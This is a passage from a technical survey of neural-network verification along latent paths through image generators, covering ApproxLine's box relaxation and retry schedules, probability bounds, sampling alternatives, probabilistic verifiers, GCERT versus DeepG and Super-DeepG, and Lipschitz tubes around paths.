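The threshold of 1,000 nodes applies to each chain separately, so 300 chains of 900 nodes each would stay exact, although they have 270,000 nodes in total. Many such chains can arise because the heuristic cuts long chains into shorter ones, which may grow again as later layers split their segments. The heuristic merges only boxes from the same walk, so two boxes from different walks remain separate even if they nearly coincide.

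Length is also an imperfect guide to which segments are safe to box. In the corner example, both segments have length 2, but only one can be boxed without making the proof fail. Whether boxing is safe depends on how the later layers combine the coordinates. A rule that examined the later weights could distinguish the two cases, but it would take more computation than measuring lengths.

### Coarsening when memory runs out

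An analyst usually can't tell in advance which values of p and k will fit in memory. Mirman and colleagues begin with the most precise settings that usually work, and make the analysis coarser if it runs out of memory. Many refinement methods work in the opposite direction, beginning with a coarse analysis and making it more precise until the proof succeeds. Mirman and colleagues found their order quicker because ApproxLine ran out of memory only occasionally and rarely ran out of time.

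If memory runs out, the program restarts with coarser settings. Mirman and colleagues used two schedules:

- Schedule A replaces p with min(1.5p, 1) and k with max(0.95k, 5).
- Schedule B replaces p with min(3p, 1) and k with max(0.95k, 5).

Starting from p = 0.02, schedule B raises p to 0.06, 0.18 and 0.54, then to 1 at the fourth retry, while schedule A takes ten retries to reach 1. The clustering parameter k changes much more slowly, falling from 100 to about 60 after ten retries and reaching its minimum of 5 after 59. Early retries therefore mainly allow longer segments into the boxes, and once p is 1, further retries only make the boxes larger.

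Mirman and colleagues used schedule A for their speed comparison on face paths and schedule B for the turning head and the mustache. In the speed comparison, restarts did not reset the 60-second limit, so failed attempts used up time that a coarser analysis might have needed.

An analyst can run ApproxLine repeatedly and accept the first run that proves the property, because each run is sound by itself. The analyst doesn't have to correct for the number of attempts, unlike a researcher who repeats a statistical test until it succeeds. The analyst should report the settings of the successful run as well as the starting values, since anyone who repeats the analysis on a larger graphics card may get a more precise result.

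A restart makes the analysis coarser everywhere, even if only one stretch of the path has too many breakpoints. An analyst could first divide the path into parts, as ExactLine's implementation can, and coarsen only the parts that still don't fit in memory, keeping the rest exact.

### GenProve and ways around the generator

GenProve (Mirman et al., 2021) builds on the same idea. Its abstract describes a verifier that scales to realistic networks and captures infinite, non-convex sets of activation vectors and distributions over them, but it doesn't mention any change to the relaxation operators, the heuristic or the retry schedule. The details above are ApproxLine's, so p and k may work differently in GenProve, and users would need to check its code to be sure.

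Other researchers have since used GenProve as a component. The code for GCERT, the framework that controls how generators are trained, can pass its latent segments to GenProve, ExactLine or a third framework, AI2/ERAN. The code is available as *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*.

Boxes reduce the memory needed to take a path through the generator, but a different design can avoid most of that memory use. Hanspal divides the classifier into early layers, which detect features, and a task head, which makes the decision. Another network, the encoding head, maps the features to a latent space. The encoding head is invertible, so the verifier can map a latent path back to features and then check only the task head. The proof doesn't use the decoder, which is needed only to train the latent space and to draw pictures of any counterexamples.

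This shorter route removes the largest network from the analysis. It also starts from the features of the original photographs, whereas ApproxLine starts from the generator's reconstructions. However, the latent space must have as many dimensions as the feature vector, because an invertible network cannot change the number of dimensions. The meaning of the path also depends partly on the classifier under test, a concern that Hanspal acknowledges. The proof covers every feature vector on the path, but some of these vectors may not correspond to any real image.

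## Bounding the share of the path on which a property holds

When a property fails somewhere on a path, an exact analysis can still find the share on which it holds by adding up the lengths of the pieces where it holds. Once ApproxLine has replaced some pieces with boxes, it usually can't compute the exact share, but it can compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on it.

### Weights

Each segment's weight is its share of the latent path, as in an exact analysis. When a ReLU splits a segment, each part gets a share of the weight proportional to its length. ApproxLine also gives boxes weights, and the weights of all segments and boxes always add up to 1.

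The layers so far act as one affine map on the part of the path that a segment represents, so the image of a point drawn uniformly from that part is uniformly distributed along the segment. An affine layer moves the segment but keeps the distribution uniform and the segment's weight unchanged.

Relative lengths measure shares of the latent path only within a single segment. In the chain of two-pixel images described earlier, the segment from (1, 2) to (−1, 3) is more than four times as long as the next one, from (−1, 3) to (−1, 3.5), yet both have weight 0.2 because they represent equal shares of the latent path. The first is longer because the image changes faster along it.

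A box that replaces a segment keeps the segment's weight, but the program no longer stores where the points lie inside the box, so they could all be in one corner. When boxes merge, the program adds their weights. A yes-or-no proof can drop a segment that a new box already covers, but to bound the share, the program must add the segment's weight to the box. Otherwise the weights sum to less than 1, and the upper bound can be too low. Checking the sum after every layer catches this mistake.

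Mirman and colleagues also allow non-uniform distributions. If F(α) is the probability of a position between 0 and α, the piece from α to α′ gets the weight F(α′) − F(α). Someone who cares mostly about frontal views could weight the middle of the turning-head path more heavily than its ends.

### Sets of distributions

Shares do not combine well from one network to the next. Suppose the generator produces a convincing face on 95% of the path, and the detector is right on 95% of convincing faces in general. The detector could still be wrong on the entire path, because every face on the path may be one it gets wrong. Mirman and colleagues therefore pass whole probability distributions from layer to layer instead of shares.

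If μ is a distribution of inputs to a function f, the pushforward f∗μ is the resulting distribution of outputs: draw x from μ, then compute f(x). The probability that it gives to a set S is

f∗μ(S) = μ({x : f(x) ∈ S}).

Pushing a distribution through the whole network gives the same result as pushing it through each layer in turn. For a uniform distribution on the path, the exact result at any layer is a list of weighted segments.

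With boxes in the list, the program no longer has a single distribution, only a set of candidates:

A = { λ₁μ₁ + … + λₖμₖ : μⱼ ∈ Mⱼ for every j }.

Here λⱼ is the weight of item j. If the item is a segment, Mⱼ contains only the uniform distribution on it. If it is a box, Mⱼ contains every distribution on that box.

Abstract interpretation analyzes a program by running it on descriptions of sets of values, such as boxes, instead of on one value at a time. Its probabilistic version uses descriptions, such as A, of sets of distributions. Mirman and colleagues believed they were the first to apply this version to neural networks.

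The true distribution starts in A. It stays there because interval arithmetic encloses the image of every point in a box, however the points are distributed. The argument still holds if boxes overlap, because the bounds only require each box's weight to be the share of the path it represents, even though that weight is then no longer the probability of landing in the box's region.

### The two bounds

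Let Y again be the set of acceptable outputs. The true share is the sum of λⱼ·μⱼ(Y) over all items in the final list. For a segment, the program finds μⱼ(Y) exactly by cutting the segment where it crosses the border of Y. A box that lies inside Y contributes its full weight, and a box that misses Y contributes nothing. Any other box contributes something between zero and its full weight. This gives

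lower bound = e + total weight of the boxes inside Y,

upper bound = e + total weight of the boxes that touch Y,

where e is the weight of the parts of segments that lie inside Y. (The paper's wording defines e as the probability of being on any segment, but the calculation it goes on to describe counts only the parts inside Y.)

The boxes inside Y count toward both the lower and upper bounds, so the bounds differ by the total weight of the undecided boxes, which touch Y without lying inside it. If the undecided boxes represent 1% of the path, the bounds are 0.01 apart, however large those boxes are.

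When Y requires several inequalities to hold at once, deciding whether a box touches Y requires solving a small linear program. A faster test rules out a box only if one of the inequalities fails everywhere on it. This test is sound, but it can count a box as touching Y when it doesn't, which raises the upper bound.

A program with a single box could only report that the share is 0, 1, or somewhere from 0 to 1. A result such as "between 0.6 and 0.8" requires several weighted items.

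A lower bound of 1 does not prove that the property holds at every point on the path, because it can fail at isolated points, which have zero length, and rounding can turn 0.99999999 into 1. To prove the property for the whole path, the program should check every item in the final list, not the sum.

### The chain of two-pixel images

Mirman and colleagues illustrate the bounds with the same chain they use to explain relaxation. Its four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The ReLU splits the first and third at their midpoints, which leaves six segments with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5) replaces the first five of these, so its weight is their sum, 0.6.

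The property is that the first class has the higher score. The difference between the two scores is

m = −0.5x₁ + 0.75x₂,

which is at least 1 on the box, so the box contributes 0.6. The last segment begins at (1, 4.5), where m = 2.875, and ends at (3.5, 2), where m = −0.25. If the program treats a segment like a box, and counts it only when all of it is acceptable, the lower bound is 0.6 and the upper bound is 1.

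But points are spread uniformly along a segment, so the program can count the acceptable part. The difference reaches zero at

β = 2.875 / (2.875 + 0.25) = 0.92.

The segment therefore contributes 0.92 × 0.4 = 0.368, and both bounds become 0.968. This share is exact even though a box represents 60% of the path, because the property holds everywhere in that box.

Suppose a stricter property requires m to be at least 1.5. On the large box, m ranges from 1 to 3.375, so the box is undecided, which loosens the bounds on the share. The last segment satisfies the property on 44% of its length and contributes 0.176 to the share.

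| How the program stores the first five segments | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box of weight 0.6 | 0.176 | 0.776 | 0.6 |
| One box for the first two (0.2), one for the next three (0.4) | 0.576 | 0.776 | 0.2 |
| Five exact segments | 0.719 | 0.719 | 0 |

With two boxes, m is at least 1.75 on the second, so only the first stays undecided. The extra box uses memory for two more points and cuts the width to a third.

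### Sampling the path instead

A much simpler way to estimate the share is to draw n random points from the path, run the networks on each, and count the successes. The Clopper-Pearson interval turns this count into bounds with a chosen confidence. For 99.99% confidence, if k of the n points succeed, the lower bound is the share at which k or more successes would have a probability of 0.00005, and the upper bound is the share at which k or fewer successes would have that probability.

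If every point succeeds, the upper end is 1 and the lower end p solves pⁿ = 0.00005. An interval of width 0.002 then needs

n = ln(0.00005) / ln(0.998) ≈ 4,950 samples.

When the property fails at some of the sampled points, bounding its share of the path requires many more samples. If the true share is p, a confidence interval of width w requires roughly 4z²·p(1 − p)/w² samples, where z = 3.89 for 99.99% confidence.

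| True share | Samples for a width of 0.002 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,950 |
| 0.99 | 150,000 |
| 0.95 | 720,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 million |

The confidence level applies only if n doesn't depend on the results. This condition fails if an analyst keeps sampling until the interval looks narrow enough, because the stopping point then depends on the samples drawn. Mirman and colleagues avoided this by sampling until the interval was narrower than 0.002, discarding those samples, and drawing a fresh set of the same size.

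Confidence that all the intervals are correct also falls as their number grows. With 40 attributes and 100 paths there are 4,000 intervals, and if each has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 40%. Dividing the allowed chance of error for each interval by 4,000 corrects for this, and it less than doubles the number of samples needed when none fail, from 4,950 to about 9,090.

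Unlike ExactLine and ApproxLine, sampling can never prove that a property holds at every point. After a million successes in a row, the lower end of the interval is about 0.99999, so the property could still fail on about a hundred-thousandth of the path.

Sampling is the better choice when only the share is needed and the network is too large for set-based analysis or isn't piecewise linear. It runs the deployed network itself, so it avoids the gap between ideal and rounded arithmetic discussed earlier. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of the size problem. For YOLO, a family of object detectors, even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory on color images of 640 by 640 pixels.

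Liu and colleagues sample random disturbances of an image to find a box that contains nearly all of the network's outputs. Then they analyze the final step, which discards duplicate detections, for every output in that box. Their formula for the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of pixels. About 2,440 samples are enough for 99.9% confidence that the box misses at most 1% of outputs. This guarantee applies to randomly drawn disturbances, so it gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for disturbances whose outputs fall outside the box.

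An analyst can also combine ApproxLine with sampling. If ApproxLine leaves 5% of the path undecided, the analyst can sample only those stretches. Estimating the share of them on which the property holds to within an interval of width 0.04 narrows the bounds for the whole path to a width of 0.002. This takes at most about 9,500 samples, whereas sampling the whole path to the same width takes about 3.8 million when the share is near one half. The combined bounds hold with 99.99% confidence rather than certainty.

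### Probabilistic verifiers for more dimensions

Other verifiers bound the probability of a property when several inputs vary at random, and many track the bounds in a similar way. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents PV, which divides the input space into boxes and computes bounds on the network's output for each one. PV adds the probability of each box that satisfies the property to the lower bound and subtracts the probability of each box that violates it from the upper bound. It then splits the remaining boxes in two, starting with the most probable, and repeats the process until the bounds are tight enough to answer the verification question.

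PV differs from ApproxLine mainly in that its boxes divide the input space, so it can always split an undecided box again. ApproxLine creates boxes in the middle of the network and never turns them back into segments, so narrowing its bounds means running at least part of the path through the network again. PV's bounds are certain except for floating-point errors, which Boetius and colleagues do not account for. On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier verifier.

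The main weakness of this approach is the number of boxes it needs. On a path, the property usually changes from true to false at single points, and one more cut near each point halves the undecided share. With five inputs, the property changes across a four-dimensional surface. If that surface is slanted relative to the axes, halving the undecided probability takes about 2⁴ = 16 times as many boxes.

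*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to place the cuts better by sampling points near the border, fitting a regression tree to them, and using the tree's cuts to form the boxes. The bounds remain certain because the samples only guide the cuts and a sound verifier checks each box. On nine ACAS Xu networks with five random inputs, the widths of the bounds were between 0.015 and 0.076. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, they were between 0.08 and 0.65, and bounds 0.65 apart barely constrain the probability. Part of each width arises because the program stops refining boxes of very low probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method still scales poorly to high dimensions in the worst case.

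They also report that plain branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine aircraft networks. This is consistent with PV's 21 seconds, because the two methods split and stop differently. The plain version always cuts the longest side and had to continue until every undecided box was improbable, whereas PV stops as soon as it can answer yes or no.

Probabilistic stars (ProbStars) are more similar to the weighted segment. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar by a center c, a matrix V, a list of linear constraints Cα ≤ d, and a normal distribution for the vector α. The ProbStar represents the points c + Vα for which α meets the constraints, and its probability is the probability that α meets them. A segment has the same form, except that α is a single number distributed uniformly between 0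 and 1. Like ExactLine, the method splits its sets where ReLUs switch, so it works only for piecewise-linear networks, and the number of sets can grow very quickly. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, which dropped improbable sets to save time, ProbStar widths were 0.046 to 0.120 on the aircraft networks and 0.36 to 0.83 on the rocket controller.

Splitting the input space is impractical for images, which have hundreds or thousands of pixels. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) instead split on whether a chosen neuron is on or off. They tested whether classifiers keep their answer with a probability of at least 95% under slight Gaussian noise, with a limit of two minutes per problem. On a fully connected digit classifier with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method decided every case, compared with 23% for PV. PV did better on the five-input aircraft networks, where it decided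 92% of cases and their method decided 48%.

BaB-prob's bounds are certain in theory, but each branch is a region with many slanted sides, and computing its probability exactly takes too long. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate it by sampling, so their results hold with a confidence that is nearly always above 99.99%. On a path, the probability can be computed exactly, because fixing the on-off state of every neuron leaves an interval whose probability is its length.

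PROVEN, an older and faster verifier, replaces the whole network with one linear lower bound and measures where that bound is positive. Its guaranteed share can be above zero on a latent path, although Mirman and colleagues argue that it would be zero because every convex relaxation includes the double exposures. In the earlier two-pixel example, with z from −2 to 2, the score is at least 0.5 − x₁, and x₁ lies below the line (z + 2)/2. The score is therefore at least −0.5 − z/2, which is positive for z below −1. A linear bound can guarantee a quarter of this path, which is still poor because the true share is 1.

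Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, apply the same kind of accounting to a generator's entire latent space. They want to show that a classifier probably gives similar outputs for two similar random images. Their algorithm, PROLIP, takes a box of latent vectors, encloses all the images the generator can produce from it, and bounds how fast the classifier's output can change among those images. If the bound is low enough, the box's probability counts toward the total. They implemented this step for a single box and only sketched the search over many boxes.

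Such a total would apply to images drawn from the generator's own distribution, unlike a result on a path, but the search would be enormous. With 32 latent dimensions, only about five in a million Gaussian vectors lie in the box where every coordinate is between −1 and 1.

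## How tight the bounds are in experiments

The gap between ApproxLine's lower and upper bounds equals the total weight of the undecided boxes, and no theorem gives its size in advance. In 2020, Mirman and colleagues measured the gap on generators of faces and handwritten digits and found it very small. Their comparison with other methods is harder to trust, because failed runs dominate the averages and the convex verifiers had to handle each path all at once.

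### Celebrity faces

The main experiment connected a generator with 74,128 neurons and 32 latent dimensions to an attribute detector with 24,676 neurons. The generator was trained for 200 epochs against two discriminators, one that distinguished its images from real photographs and one that distinguished latent vectors from Gaussian samples. The experiment used the 100 paths described earlier, each between two pictures of the same celebrity. Mirman and colleagues bounded the consistency of every attribute on every path and averaged the results.

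All methods had a limit of 60 seconds on a GeForce GTX 1080, a graphics card listed with 12 GB of memory. ApproxLine started with p = 0.02 and k = 100. It had three competitors:

- Exact analysis ran the same program with the boxes switched off.
- Sampling drew random points until the 99.99% confidence interval was narrower than 0.002.
- The hybrid zonotope enclosed all the images on a path in a single zonotope. To save memory, it stores part of its error as a plain box.

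ApproxLine took less than 30 seconds on average and produced bounds with a mean width below 0.002. Exact analysis and sampling were about as fast, but their bounds were much wider on average because exact analysis often ran out of memory and sampling often ran out of time. The hybrid zonotope was the fastest method, but it proved nothing.

### What the averages measure

A failed run counted as the interval from 0 to 1, which has width 1. With 100 pairs, one failure would add 0.01 to the mean width, five times ApproxLine's average. So if each run covered all 40 attributes of a pair, ApproxLine can't have failed on any pair.

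For exact analysis, a successful run has width zero and a run that runs out of memory counts as width one, so the mean width is the fraction of runs that failed. A mean width of 0.4, for example, would mean that 40 of the 100 runs ran out of memory.

This scoring is fair to a user who needs an answer for every pair and gets none when the program crashes. But a better program would keep its partial results when it runs out of memory or time. If it worked through the path in parts, as ExactLine's implementation does, and finished 90% of the path before the limit, its bounds on the whole path would be 0.1 apart.

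The scoring rule penalizes sampling even more. Suppose the true share is 0.95 and time runs out after 100,000 samples. The confidence interval is then about 0.005 wide, and it is valid because the time limit, rather than the results, determined when sampling stopped. The experiment would still record a width of 1. Sampling also could not win clearly, because it stopped as soon as its interval was narrower than 0.002, a target that Mirman and colleagues chose to match ApproxLine's best result.

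The timeouts are somewhat surprising. For a share of 0.95, reaching the required width takes about 720,000 samples, or 1.44 million with the second, fresh set. The detector needs about 3.7 million multiplications per image, so processing all the samples takes about 11 trillion operations, including additions. A GTX 1080 can do roughly 9 trillion per second at its theoretical peak. The generator adds to the work, and real programs run well below the peak, but a 60-second limit is still generous. Shares near one half need about five times as many samples, which may explain some of the timeouts. So the claim that ApproxLine scales to larger networks than sampling does is based on one strict target width and one implementation.

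Current data-center graphics cards have more than ten times the memory of the card in the experiment, so many of the exact runs that failed in 2020 would probably finish today. But generators have grown too, and a modern face generator may exhaust a modern card's memory just as easily.

ApproxLine's figure is an average over 40 attributes, so a single attribute could have a width of 0.08. The paths were also fairly easy, because both endpoints had the same labels and most attributes would not be expected to change in between. Paths between people who differ in several attributes would be a harder test, because every attribute that differs has to cross its boundary at least once.

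### Handwritten digits

Mirman and colleagues also tested two more precise methods, an ordinary zonotope verifier and DeepZono, which encloses the bend of each ReLU more tightly. These needed too much memory for the face networks, so the tests used MNIST digits and smaller networks. The generator had 50 latent dimensions, and the detector's attribute i meant "this is the digit i". All methods analyzed 100 pairs, and none timed out.

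| Method | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxLine | Mean width below 0.002 in under 30 seconds | Less than half the time of exact analysis |
| Exact analysis | Often ran out of memory | Exact results |
| Sampling | Often ran out of time | Not tested |
| Hybrid zonotope | Fastest, proved nothing | Not tested |
| Zonotope, DeepZono | Needed too much memory | Fast, proved nothing |

The paper gives two different sizes for the digit networks. Its main text has 74,128 neurons for the generator and 23,820 for the detector, while the appendix has 14,512 and 4,804. The appendix is more likely to be right. Its detector has a layer of 16 channels and a layer of 32 channels, each of which halves the image's side, followed by a layer of 100 neurons. For MNIST's 28 by 28 images this gives

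16·14·14 + 32·7·7 + 100 = 4,804.

The main text also lists the same size for the digit generator as for the face generator, which suggests a copying mistake. Using the appendix's figures, the two digit networks together have about a fifth as many neurons as the face networks. This would help explain why exact analysis fitted in memory.

On the digits, ApproxLine also ran with much coarser settings (p = 0.95 and k = 25), so in a long chain it could replace all but the longest 5% of segments with boxes. Exact analysis has little disadvantage on networks this small. It takes more than twice as long, but it leaves no part of the result undecided and has no parameters to choose.

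### Turning heads

The next experiment compared four face generators on one photograph and its mirror image. Two were of the type used in the main experiment, and two were variational autoencoders, a common design that trains the encodings to resemble Gaussian samples. One generator of each type had 32 latent dimensions and the other had 64, and all four trained for 20 epochs.

Even for the worst of the four, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes are classified correctly at every point of the path. The other eight are each misclassified somewhere on it. The boxes therefore didn't prevent any proofs, and a complete verifier would have proved the same 32 attributes.

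The bounds on the shares were tighter still, with the widest pair less than 0.000003 apart, and no computation took more than 50 seconds. At this scale rounding begins to matter. PyTorch, the library that Mirman and colleagues used, works in single precision by default. Adding 10,000 weights one after another that way can give an error of 0.0006 in the worst case, and an error of a few millionths would be ordinary. Summing in double precision, or in a better order, shrinks this error with very little extra computation. Shares published to six decimal places should be summed in one of these ways, and the rounding of the breakpoints should be checked too.

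The 64-dimensional adversarially trained generator was the most successful of the four. That ranking comes from a single face, and high consistency doesn't always mean that a generator is good. Hanspal points out that if a decoder can't reproduce variation in an attribute, verification may wrongly suggest that the classifier is insensitive to it. In the extreme case, a generator that produces the same face for every latent vector has a consistency of 1 for all 40 attributes. A fair ranking needs a second measure, such as how well each generator reconstructs photographs or how far the head turns.

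### Adding a mustache

For the mustache path, which adds up to 2m to the encoding of one photograph, ApproxLine proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", are correct along the whole path. The specification excludes "mustache" because that attribute is supposed to change, so 30 of 39 may be the better figure.

ApproxLine guaranteed that the share of the path on which "no beard" was correct is between 0.83522 and 0.83528. Getting an interval this narrow by sampling would take about 2.3 billion samples, even at 99.99% confidence rather than a guarantee.

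It is less clear whether anyone needs the share to five decimal places. About 83,000 samples would be enough to estimate it to within an interval of width 0.01, and the choice of endpoint affects the result far more than that. Suppose the detector changes its answer only once, at 83.5% of the path, where the generator has added 1.67 times the mustache vector m. If the path ended at m instead of 2m, the attribute would hold everywhere, and if it ended at 3m, the share would be about 56%, provided the answer didn't change back. The definition of the property gives no reason to choose 2m over m or 3m.

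The failure may not be a detector error either. People with mustaches often have beards, so the mustache vector probably adds some of both. If the generated face has a beard near the end of the path, the detector should stop reporting "no beard".

These are ApproxLine's results. GenProve, which Mirman and colleagues presented a year later, may do better.

### Rotation: GCERT against DeepG

Unlike a turning head, a flat rotation has a formula that gives the correct image at each angle, so methods based on latent paths have to compete with methods that use the formula directly. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* compares GCERT with DeepG, a 2019 verifier for rotations, translations and similar changes.

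The comparison measures how far apart the lower and upper bounds on a pixel are, on average:

| Change | GCERT | DeepG | Reduction from DeepG to GCERT | Excess of DeepG over GCERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.075 | 0.120 | 37.5% | 60% |
| Translation | 0.087 | 0.144 | 40% | 66% |

The paper reports the gain as around 40% in its evaluation and around 60% in its introduction. The first figure is the reduction in width. The introduction doesn't define the second, but it matches the rotation result, where DeepG's bounds are 1.6 times as wide as GCERT's, or 60% wider. The two figures therefore appear to describe the same finding.

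GCERT and DeepG enclose different sets, so GCERT's narrower bounds are not "tighter" in the usual sense of leaving less room around the same set. DeepG's bounds contain every image that the rotation formula can produce from the original photograph. GCERT's contain the images that a generator produces along a latent segment, which resemble rotated photographs only as far as training has succeeded. A generator that blurs its images slightly reduces the contrast between neighboring pixels, so each pixel changes less as the image turns, and the bounds become narrower without any improvement in the analysis. The measured widths therefore show that GCERT gives the classifier's verifier a smaller set to check, but not that this set contains all the true rotations.

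GCERT took about 0.2 seconds per image, compared with about 2 seconds for DeepG. The paper does not present this difference as an advantage of GCERT, because GCERT ran on a GPU and DeepG ran on a CPU.

### What Super-DeepG changes

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference with Super-DeepG, a program that computes the same kind of bounds as DeepG but runs on a GPU.

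When an image rotates, each pixel of the new image takes its brightness from a point that usually lies between pixels of the old one, so the program blends the nearest four. As the angle θ increases, the brightness of a given pixel follows an irregular curve g(θ). DeepG encloses this curve between two straight lines. It finds the lower one as follows:

1. It computes the brightness at a number of sample angles and chooses the line Aθ + B that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
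2. It computes a number L that limits how fast the gap between curve and line can change with the angle.
3. It lowers the line far enough to cover the angles between the samples.

Suppose step 3 divides a range of w degrees into N equal parts and measures the gap in the middle of each. No angle is more than w/(2N) from a midpoint, so everywhere in the range

gap ≥ (smallest gap at a midpoint) − L·w/(2N).

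With L = 0.2 per degree, a range of 1 degree and a single part, the program has to allow for 0.1, a tenth of the brightness scale. With 250 parts, it has to allow for only 0.0004.

In step 1, DeepG runs a linear-programming solver separately for each pixel, and in step 3 it repeatedly divides the part with the lowest bound. Neither procedure suits a GPU. Cohen and colleagues noticed that the best line in step 1 must touch at least one sample, because otherwise raising it would reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG therefore uses a short formula to compute the best line through each sample and keeps the best one. For step 3, it uses a fixed grid of equal parts. It can then process all pixels and parts at once, and it passes the resulting bounds to CROWN, a verifier that carries linear bounds through the classifier.

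An image counts as certified only if the classifier is provably right for the whole range of the transformation. On the first 100 test images of each dataset, the results included:

| Test | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° either way | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR10, rotation up to 10° either way | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
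| CIFAR10, scaling | 69% | 75% | 248.13 | 0.83 |
| MNIST, translation | 98% | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |

Super-DeepG's largest speedup over DeepG is 526-fold. Part of this comes from the hardware, since Super-DeepG ran on a 32 GB Tesla V100 GPU and DeepG on a 20-core CPU. Cohen and colleagues also note that DeepG ran more slowly on their machine than in its original paper.

GCERT's tenfold speed advantage over DeepG therefore can't be assumed to hold over Super-DeepG. The times of 0.2 and 0.40 seconds aren't directly comparable, because the networks, images, ranges and graphics cards differ, and Cohen and colleagues did not test GCERT. Super-DeepG changes the comparison of widths less, since its bounds should be about as wide as DeepG's at the same range of angles. But it is fast enough for an analyst to use much narrower ranges, on which the lines fit the curve more closely.

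For rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, it is better to start from the mathematical formula than from a generator, because the result covers the real transformed images and there is no generator to train or trust. Hanspal, who also verifies sets in latent space, describes the latent-space approach as most useful for changes that are difficult to define mathematically. GenProve and GCERT are therefore better suited to changes in pose, age and hairstyle.

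Using finer subdivisions increases the number of pieces faster in two dimensions than in one. Super-DeepG divided 60 degrees of rotation into 60 intervals. Translation has a horizontal and a vertical part, so Super-DeepG divided a square with sides of length 2 into 100 smaller squares with sides of 0.2. Subdivisions ten times as fine in each dimension would require 600 intervals for rotation and 10,000 squares for translation.

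### Splitting the path for a convex verifier

Super-DeepG's results are also relevant to the face experiments because CROWN, like the zonotope methods, uses convex relaxations. Mirman and colleagues gave the zonotope methods the whole path as a single input, but the corner example above shows that one cut can be enough to make a failed convex analysis succeed.

Cohen and colleagues measured how much it helps to split the input range into smaller intervals. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, with 6-degree intervals, Super-DeepG certified 86% of images and PWL, a slower verifier with a tighter relaxation, certified 91%. With 1-degree intervals, Super-DeepG certified 98%, which was every image the classifier got right. It took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with a published 28.3 seconds for PWL. On this one-dimensional range, narrow intervals with a looser relaxation did better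 than wide intervals with a tighter one.

Cutting the path into parts also lets a convex verifier bound the share of the path on which a property holds. With 1,000 equal parts, each has weight 0.001, and the total weight of the parts where the verifier proves the property is a lower bound on that share. An attribute that changes once along the path usually leaves at least one part undecided. If the verifier left two parts undecided per attribute on average, the mean width of the bounds would be 0.002, about the same as ApproxLine's.

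Analyzing 1,000 parts within the 60-second limit leaves 0.06 seconds for each. The verifier can instead start with the whole path and halve only the parts it can't decide. Isolating a single change to within 1/1,024 of the path takes ten rounds of halving and, in the best case, about 20 runs.

The best case may be far from what happens with a real generator. If a path has 10,000 breakpoints, each of the 1,000 parts still contains about ten of them, and each one can loosen the zonotope. Results for FGV, a very fast verifier that encloses each step of a rotation in simple intervals, suggest that splitting more finely may not help enough. On a CIFAR10 classifier trained to suit it, FGV split 20 degrees into 100,000 intervals and certified 63% of the images in about a second each. On a classifier without that training, it certified 23% with a million intervals and still 23% with ten million,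 which took 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG certified 65% on the second classifier with 20 intervals.

Later work has not settled how well a split convex analysis would do on generators. PV, the branch-and-bound verifier discussed above, splits its input this way but was not tested on latent paths through an image generator. Hanspal passes latent sets to VeriNet, an ordinary verifier based on linear programming, but bypasses the decoder, which is the part that makes the face paths difficult. Hanspal's "segments" may also be larger than lines, because the published formula gives each latent coordinate its own α between 0 and 1. Read literally, this describes the whole box with the two encodings at opposite corners.

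The missing experiment would run DeepZono or CROWN with repeated halving of the path, on the same 100 pairs and two networks, and give exact analysis credit for the parts it completes. Until someone runs it, the 2020 results support ApproxLine's precision much better than they support its superiority over convex methods.

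## What a result on a line leaves uncovered

A line segment has zero volume in a latent space of two or more dimensions, so a proof about a path doesn't cover any point beside it. A ReLU network can behave perfectly on the path and fail right next to it. Take the score

s(x, y) = 1 − 1000·max(y − 0.001, 0)

on the path where y = 0. The score is 1 at every point and its gradient is zero, so nothing on the path gives any warning. At y = 0.003, the score is −1.

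To cover more than one path, an analyst can widen it into a tube, analyze many paths, treat the paths as a random sample, analyze two-dimensional slices, or verify whole boxes of latent vectors.

### Widening the path into a tube

A Lipschitz constant of the score is a number L that limits how fast the score can change:

|s(z) − s(z′)| ≤ L·‖z − z′‖ for all latent vectors z and z′.

If the score has Lipschitz constant L and is at least m on the whole path, it is at least m − L·r at every point within a distance r of the path. This bound is positive when r is less than m/L, so the property holds in a tube of radius m/L around the path. With m = 0.5 and L = 20, the radius is 0.025.

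The best possible m is the lowest score in ExactLine's list. The tube can also be wider where the score is higher. On a stretch where the score is at least 2, the same L gives a radius of 0.1.

Finding L is harder. The usual bound multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices, the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase distances, so they don't increase the bound. Ten layers that each stretch vectors by at most a factor of 2 give L = 1,024, which shrinks the radius to about 0.0005. The true constant may be far smaller, because a change would reach the bound only if it pointed in the direction each layer stretches most.

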